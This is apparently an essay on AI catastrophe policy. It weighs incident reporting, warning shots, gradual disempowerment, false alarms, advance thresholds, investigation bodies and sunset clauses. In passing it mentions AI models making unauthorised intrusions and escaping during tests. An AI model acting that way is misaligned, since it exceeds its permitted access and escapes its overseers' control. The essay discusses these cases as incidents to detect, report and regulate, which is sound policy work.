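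A reporting deadline that starts at detection also does nothing about incidents that nobody detects. Anthropic's earliest cases went unnoticed for three months, and a 48-hour rule would not have shortened that time. To be useful, a reporting rule has to come with a duty to search test records regularly and some penalty for failing to do so.

Reports are most informative when companies also state how many tests they ran. Anthropic's six unauthorised intrusions came from about 141,000 runs. If, for example, a company normally had six per 141,000 runs and the cases were independent, chance alone would produce 12 or more in that many runs only about 2% of the time. A regulator could announce in advance that such a result will trigger an inspection. Officials would then act on the agreed number even if the incidents attracted little coverage or an election dominated the news.

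The calculation has weaknesses. Related failures tend to cluster, and Anthropic's six cases involved only three organisations. Harder tests could raise the number even if the models were no more dangerous. A company that searches carefully for incidents will also look worse than one that does not, which is a reason to protect companies that report promptly and punish those that conceal incidents.

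Governments can also share incident reports with each other. Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents along with their dialogue. The channel will help only if each government learns about incidents at its own companies, and the United States has no general federal law that requires companies to report them.

Even complete reporting does not oblige anyone to act. When the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, it kept the information but removed the outside pressure to respond to it. Starting in 2027, California's law requires an annual public summary of the incidents that companies report, without naming the companies. Because the law's definition of an incident leaves out most near misses, the first summary could be almost empty, but that would not be evidence that nothing went wrong.

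## What goes wrong when policy waits for a decisive event

The lawyers who expect Congress to pass comprehensive AI legislation only after a major incident may be right. But planning around such an incident carries three risks: the incident may never come in a form that people recognise, it may provoke an excessive or misdirected response, and people may wait for it instead of doing work they could do now.

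### Dangers without a decisive event

Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that rapid progress in AI may produce no useful shock, partly because safeguards prevent small disasters. If a model could help with an attack but has good safeguards, amateurs will mostly fail to misuse it. The first harm that anyone notices may then come from a determined group that got around the safeguards or stole the model.

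An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 1,000 people or groups want to misuse a model, of whom 990 could do only minor harm and 10 could cause a disaster. Without safeguards, the first incident has a 1% chance of being a disaster. If safeguards stop 99.9% of the minor attackers and 80% of the serious ones, about one minor incident and two disasters remain, and that chance rises to about 67% (2 out of 2.99). The safeguards are well worth having because they prevent eight of the ten disasters, but they also remove nearly all the warnings.

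Leicht also expects near misses to get little attention and job losses to be too gradual to make headlines. For example, large consulting and software firms might hire slightly fewer people each year without causing people to leave any town en masse. The break-ins of July 2026 are partial evidence against his prediction about near misses, since they did limited damage and still received plenty of coverage.

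In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an accumulative risk, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She imagines a scenario in 2040 in which deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments use AI to watch their citizens. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

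The dramatic event in this scenario comes too late to serve as a warning. It could also mislead officials, who would naturally blame poor security at power companies, even though a healthier society might have survived the blackout. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a local failure can spread everywhere, as Covid did. That is a good reason to think a collapse could be global, but a weaker one to think it would be permanent, since most economies recovered from Covid within a few years.

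Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a path to catastrophe that requires no triggering event and no AI system that seeks power or deceives anyone. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers. Workers have received about 60% of America's national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, people would have less to spend. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to rivals that did not.

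Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why people might not stop the process. Its early stages could look like prosperity, with the economy growing and many people getting richer while their share of economic power shrank. The obvious remedies could also fail together. Voters might ask the government to protect human jobs, for example, but companies that profit from AI could use their wealth to influence both the government and the voters. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

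| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | One superintelligent system | Harms from many AI systems that make each other worse | Competition to replace people with AI |
| Dramatic event | The catastrophe itself | A trigger near the end, possibly a modest one | None needed |
| Suggested oversight | Central control of advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation | Many bodies that watch different sectors and share data | Estimates of how much influence people have lost, and protection of what remains |

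Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that both accounts of slow catastrophe describe how one harm makes another worse but largely leave out how people might fight back. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the American screenwriters who demanded limits on AI in 2023. If he is right, slow harms will cause much visible conflict long before any collapse. The votes against data centres in November 2026 support him, because people organised over water and electricity bills without waiting for a catastrophe.

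However, resistance does not always correct the problem. Jedlička accepts that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes also work only while employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take that leverage away. Visible conflict could therefore peak while workers still have some power, and it would be a useful warning if governments acted on it then.

Some dangers would be sudden. A group that used AI to make and release a dangerous virus could cause a disaster within weeks, and protecting people's jobs would do nothing to prevent it. For this reason, Kasirzadeh recommends both kinds of oversight.

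### False alarms and misplaced remedies

People who respond to a shock have to decide quickly, while they are frightened, and their fear may be unjustified. Mueller's *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) lists earlier predictions of doom. After the First World War, a British prime minister warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was heading for a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Mueller thinks today's alarmists are more careful, because someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade can claim to have been 90% right if nothing happens.

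His list is weaker evidence than it looks. No such list could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it. The record on lesser catastrophes is more informative and less reassuring. The war that people feared after 1918 came and killed tens of millions, although European civilisation survived. A similar list in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* includes a 2019 warning about the next pandemic among the panics that proved wrong, but Covid appeared by the end of that year and killed millions of people.

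A long run of false alarms should still make people more sceptical of the next one. Laplace's rule of succession is an old formula for someone who starts with no idea how often a kind of prediction comes true:

probability that the next one is true = (number true so far + 1) / (number so far + 2)

After 20 false alarms, the formula gives 1/22, or about 4.5%. The estimate is crude because it treats every alarm as equally well founded. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* also treats the regularity of such predictions as a reason for suspicion, but it acknowledges that each has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately.

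People prevented some feared outcomes by acting. Governments phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Farmers and plant breeders did much to disprove a 1964 prediction of an age of famine, which is also on the CSIS list. Mueller himself approvingly quotes a New York Times editorial arguing that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. But society is unlikely to decide that unless enough people are already worried. Fear can also prompt action that is not enough. According to Palladium, fear of another world war led to the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships in the 1920s but did not prevent the war.

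Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, worries more about the harm rushed rules could do. He argues that AI is a tool with different uses in fields such as medicine, communications and national security, rather than a single thing to regulate, so existing laws can deal with it with some changes. He notes that President Trump and Lina Khan, a tough regulator of big companies under President Biden, both took roughly this position in September 2026. Lind's approach works well for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice but less well for a model that escapes during a test, because nobody has yet put that model to use in any field.

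Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* makes the comparison with Covid more explicitly. It argues that governments learn less from their mistakes when they act to prevent a catastrophe, because they can describe failures as necessary and keep their reasons secret. The institute is a prominent critic of Covid restrictions, so it is not a neutral source. The American restriction on Claude Fable 5 fits its argument, since officials published no evidence for the restriction. But the restriction lasted only 18 days, and the main federal response to the September alarm was a voluntary accord. Up to December 2026, American responses to AI alarms were more often weak than excessive.

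A response can also address the wrong problem. Klein (2026), in *Headlines Warn of an AI Apocalypse. How Should Schools Respond?*, reports that experts expected the September headlines to encourage school districts to ban or pause AI tools. New York and Los Angeles had recently restricted students' use of AI, although there is no evidence that fear of extinction was the reason. Keeping chatbots out of classrooms would not stop a company from building a dangerous model, though schools may have other good reasons to do it, including privacy and the worry that pupils will let chatbots think for them.

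Leicht compares misdirected policy to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along its German border in the 1930s. The French had noticed the danger but prepared for the previous war, and in 1940 the German army went around the line. Leicht thinks the first big AI shock will matter most, because politicians will then take positions and write laws that are hard to change. If that shock is a deepfake that causes a stock market panic, AI policy may concentrate on deepfakes for years. But ChatGPT, DeepSeek R1, the July break-ins and Jacob Coxon's resignation each turned the debate to a different subject, which gives some reason to doubt that the first shock will be so decisive.

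Critics also disagree about which remedy would be a mistake. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* warns that a ban on advanced AI could block systems that would help scientists develop vaccines. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the industry has set the terms of the debate, with reporters deferring to people who build AI and ignoring its critics. If officials also defer to the industry, they may choose remedies that suit the companies. The White House Accord somewhat supports this concern because it lets each company pick its own auditor.

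### Hoping for a disaster

The essay that imagined an AI system killing thousands of intensive-care patients was a reply to campaigners who hope a warning shot will rescue their cause. Its author, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, considers this hope callous and mistaken about how people learn. In the author's view, an event works as a warning only for people who already understand the risk well enough to see what the event means and what to do next. The essay gives the author's own reaction to ChatGPT as an example. The author had followed debates about whether machines could ever master language, took ChatGPT's release as a sign that human-level AI was close, left a job in another field and founded a campaign group. The author thinks the surprise would have passed without that background.

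The September alarm counts against the strongest version of this claim, because it reached many people who had barely thought about AI. Newcomers were also the most likely to raise their estimates of the risk at the Harvard discussion of AI extinction. People can evidently become alarmed without much preparation. Understanding may matter more for what they do afterwards, since Coxon's audience had no agreed demand to make of their governments.

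Who understands the risk may also matter more than how many people do. Most European voters knew little about general-purpose AI when ChatGPT appeared, but officials and campaigners in Brussels had been working on the subject for more than a year and were able to change a bill already in progress. Convincing a few hundred officials before an event could therefore achieve more than giving millions of people a vague idea of the danger.

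Nobody has measured whether hoping for a disaster makes people work less. The nearest example is the executive who told Stuart Russell that a Chernobyl-scale disaster was the best case. He expected others to act after a catastrophe while his own company carried on. Campaigners have often kept working without waiting for a disaster. California passed its law on catastrophic AI risk without any new disaster, after a senator had spent almost two years on the subject. Relying on a disaster could still distort campaigners' judgement, because they would have less reason to welcome the repair of small failures and more reason to exaggerate ambiguous ones.

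Preparing for a policy window is different from hoping for a disaster. A hospital that rehearses for a train crash does not want one to happen. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the work would still be useful if no event came, as a law requiring companies to report incidents would be. A publicity campaign that cannot begin until people have died fails this test. Leicht similarly concludes that people should prepare better for shocks and depend on them less.

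### Drafts and advocates

The most common proposal is to have bills written, and people ready to argue for them, before an event happens. This gives campaigners something to do other than wait, and it reduces the risk that legislators write a bad law in a hurry. The historical evidence for preparing early is fairly good. Negotiators completed the conventions on nuclear accidents only five months after Chernobyl because they started from existing guidelines, and earthquake policy benefited from scientists who kept pressing for prevention between disasters.

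But a draft is not enough without political agreement. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a count of more than 150 federal AI bills in the 2023–2024 Congress, and Congress has still not passed a general law on catastrophic AI risk. Preparation also helps any side that has done it, as it helped supporters of looser gun laws after mass shootings. A ready draft can make a misdirected response more likely if no other draft is available.

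Leicht therefore recommends broader coalitions. If people who worry about catastrophe already work with trade unions and critics of present-day AI, they will still be heard when a shock turns out to be about jobs or deepfakes. The idea is plausible but largely untested, and a drawback is that each partner will want its own demands in the bill.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

A threshold commits officials to act when a measurement reaches a set level, even if nothing dramatic has happened. It is the proposal best suited to slow harms. Kasirzadeh wants a network of oversight bodies to watch for accumulated disruption approaching a critical level, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She leaves others to work out the levels.

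Whether a rule responds to gradual change can depend on its baseline. Suppose the share of a government's welfare decisions that no human checks starts at zero and rises by three percentage points a year. A rule triggered by a rise of more than five points in a year would never take effect, even though the share would reach 60% after 20 years. A rule triggered when the share passes 25% would take effect in the ninth year.

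American unemployment insurance has had the same difficulty. Since 1970, people in a state with high unemployment have been able to get extra weeks of benefits without a new vote in Congress. But under the usual rule, the state's unemployment rate also had to be well above its level in the previous two years. After the financial crisis of 2008, unemployment stayed high for so long that states risked losing the extra weeks before their economies had recovered. In December 2010 Congress temporarily let them also compare the rate with an earlier year. The programme shows that an automatic trigger can last for decades, but that a badly chosen baseline can stop the benefits while people still need them.

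Governments collect unemployment figures, but they have no comparable measure of how much control people have given up to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems could decline so subtly that nobody notices until people have ceded their authority. It suggests tracking the same systems over time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for warning signs of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots. Taking a chatbot's advice does not count by itself, but it can if the advice distorts a person's view of reality or leads to value judgements that are not really their own. This kind of research could give governments a measure on which to set a threshold, provided that AI companies share the data.

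Officials would also have to agree on what the threshold triggers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that people may welcome more capable AI for its benefits, which means much of the work of managing gradual loss of control has to come later, such as making sure people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs. A threshold for job losses might therefore trigger income support, while one for escapes from tests might trigger an inspection or a halt to testing.

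### Investigation bodies

Leicht's main practical proposal is to get much better at identifying AI's part in a disaster. A cyberattack that used AI may look like the work of a skilled human team, and governments may respond to the wrong cause before anyone discovers AI's role. In July 2026, the public learned who was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in after five days, but only because OpenAI came forward, which a criminal group would not have done.

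The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, is a useful example for an AI investigator. It usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month and a full one after a year or more. If public attention halves every six weeks, as in the simple model of attention to an alarm, about 61% of it remains after 30 days but almost none after a year. An AI investigator should therefore publish the basic facts early, even if the full explanation takes much longer. It would also need the legal power to demand a company's records.

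The United States has tried something similar for computer security. The Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022. In 2024 the board blamed a Chinese intrusion into American officials' email on a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. The board was useful, but it depended on an executive order, whereas Congress established the transport investigators by law. Investigators of either kind would help less with gradual disempowerment, which may never cause an accident for them to investigate.

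### Review and sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, while a review clause only requires someone to re-examine it. Both are meant to correct an excessive response. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* warns that frightened democracies may adopt emergency powers whose damage outlasts the fear. There is some evidence that sunset clauses help. For example, the power that the US government had used to collect phone records in bulk lapsed under one.

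Sunset clauses can also end rules that people still want. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, then let the ban lapse in 2004, although polls showed that most Americans supported it. Suppose an AI safety law needs renewal every four years and has an 80% chance of being renewed each time. After three renewal votes over 12 years, it has a 51% chance of still being in force (0.8³). An ordinary federal programme, with about a 1% chance of ending each year, has an 89% chance of lasting that long (0.99¹²).

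The choice between an expiry clause and a review clause should therefore depend on whether it would be worse to keep the law too long or to lose it too early. An emergency power to block a model in secret could do a lot of harm if it outlived its purpose, so it should expire unless legislators renew it. A duty to report incidents costs companies little and is most useful when few people are paying attention, so a regular review is enough.
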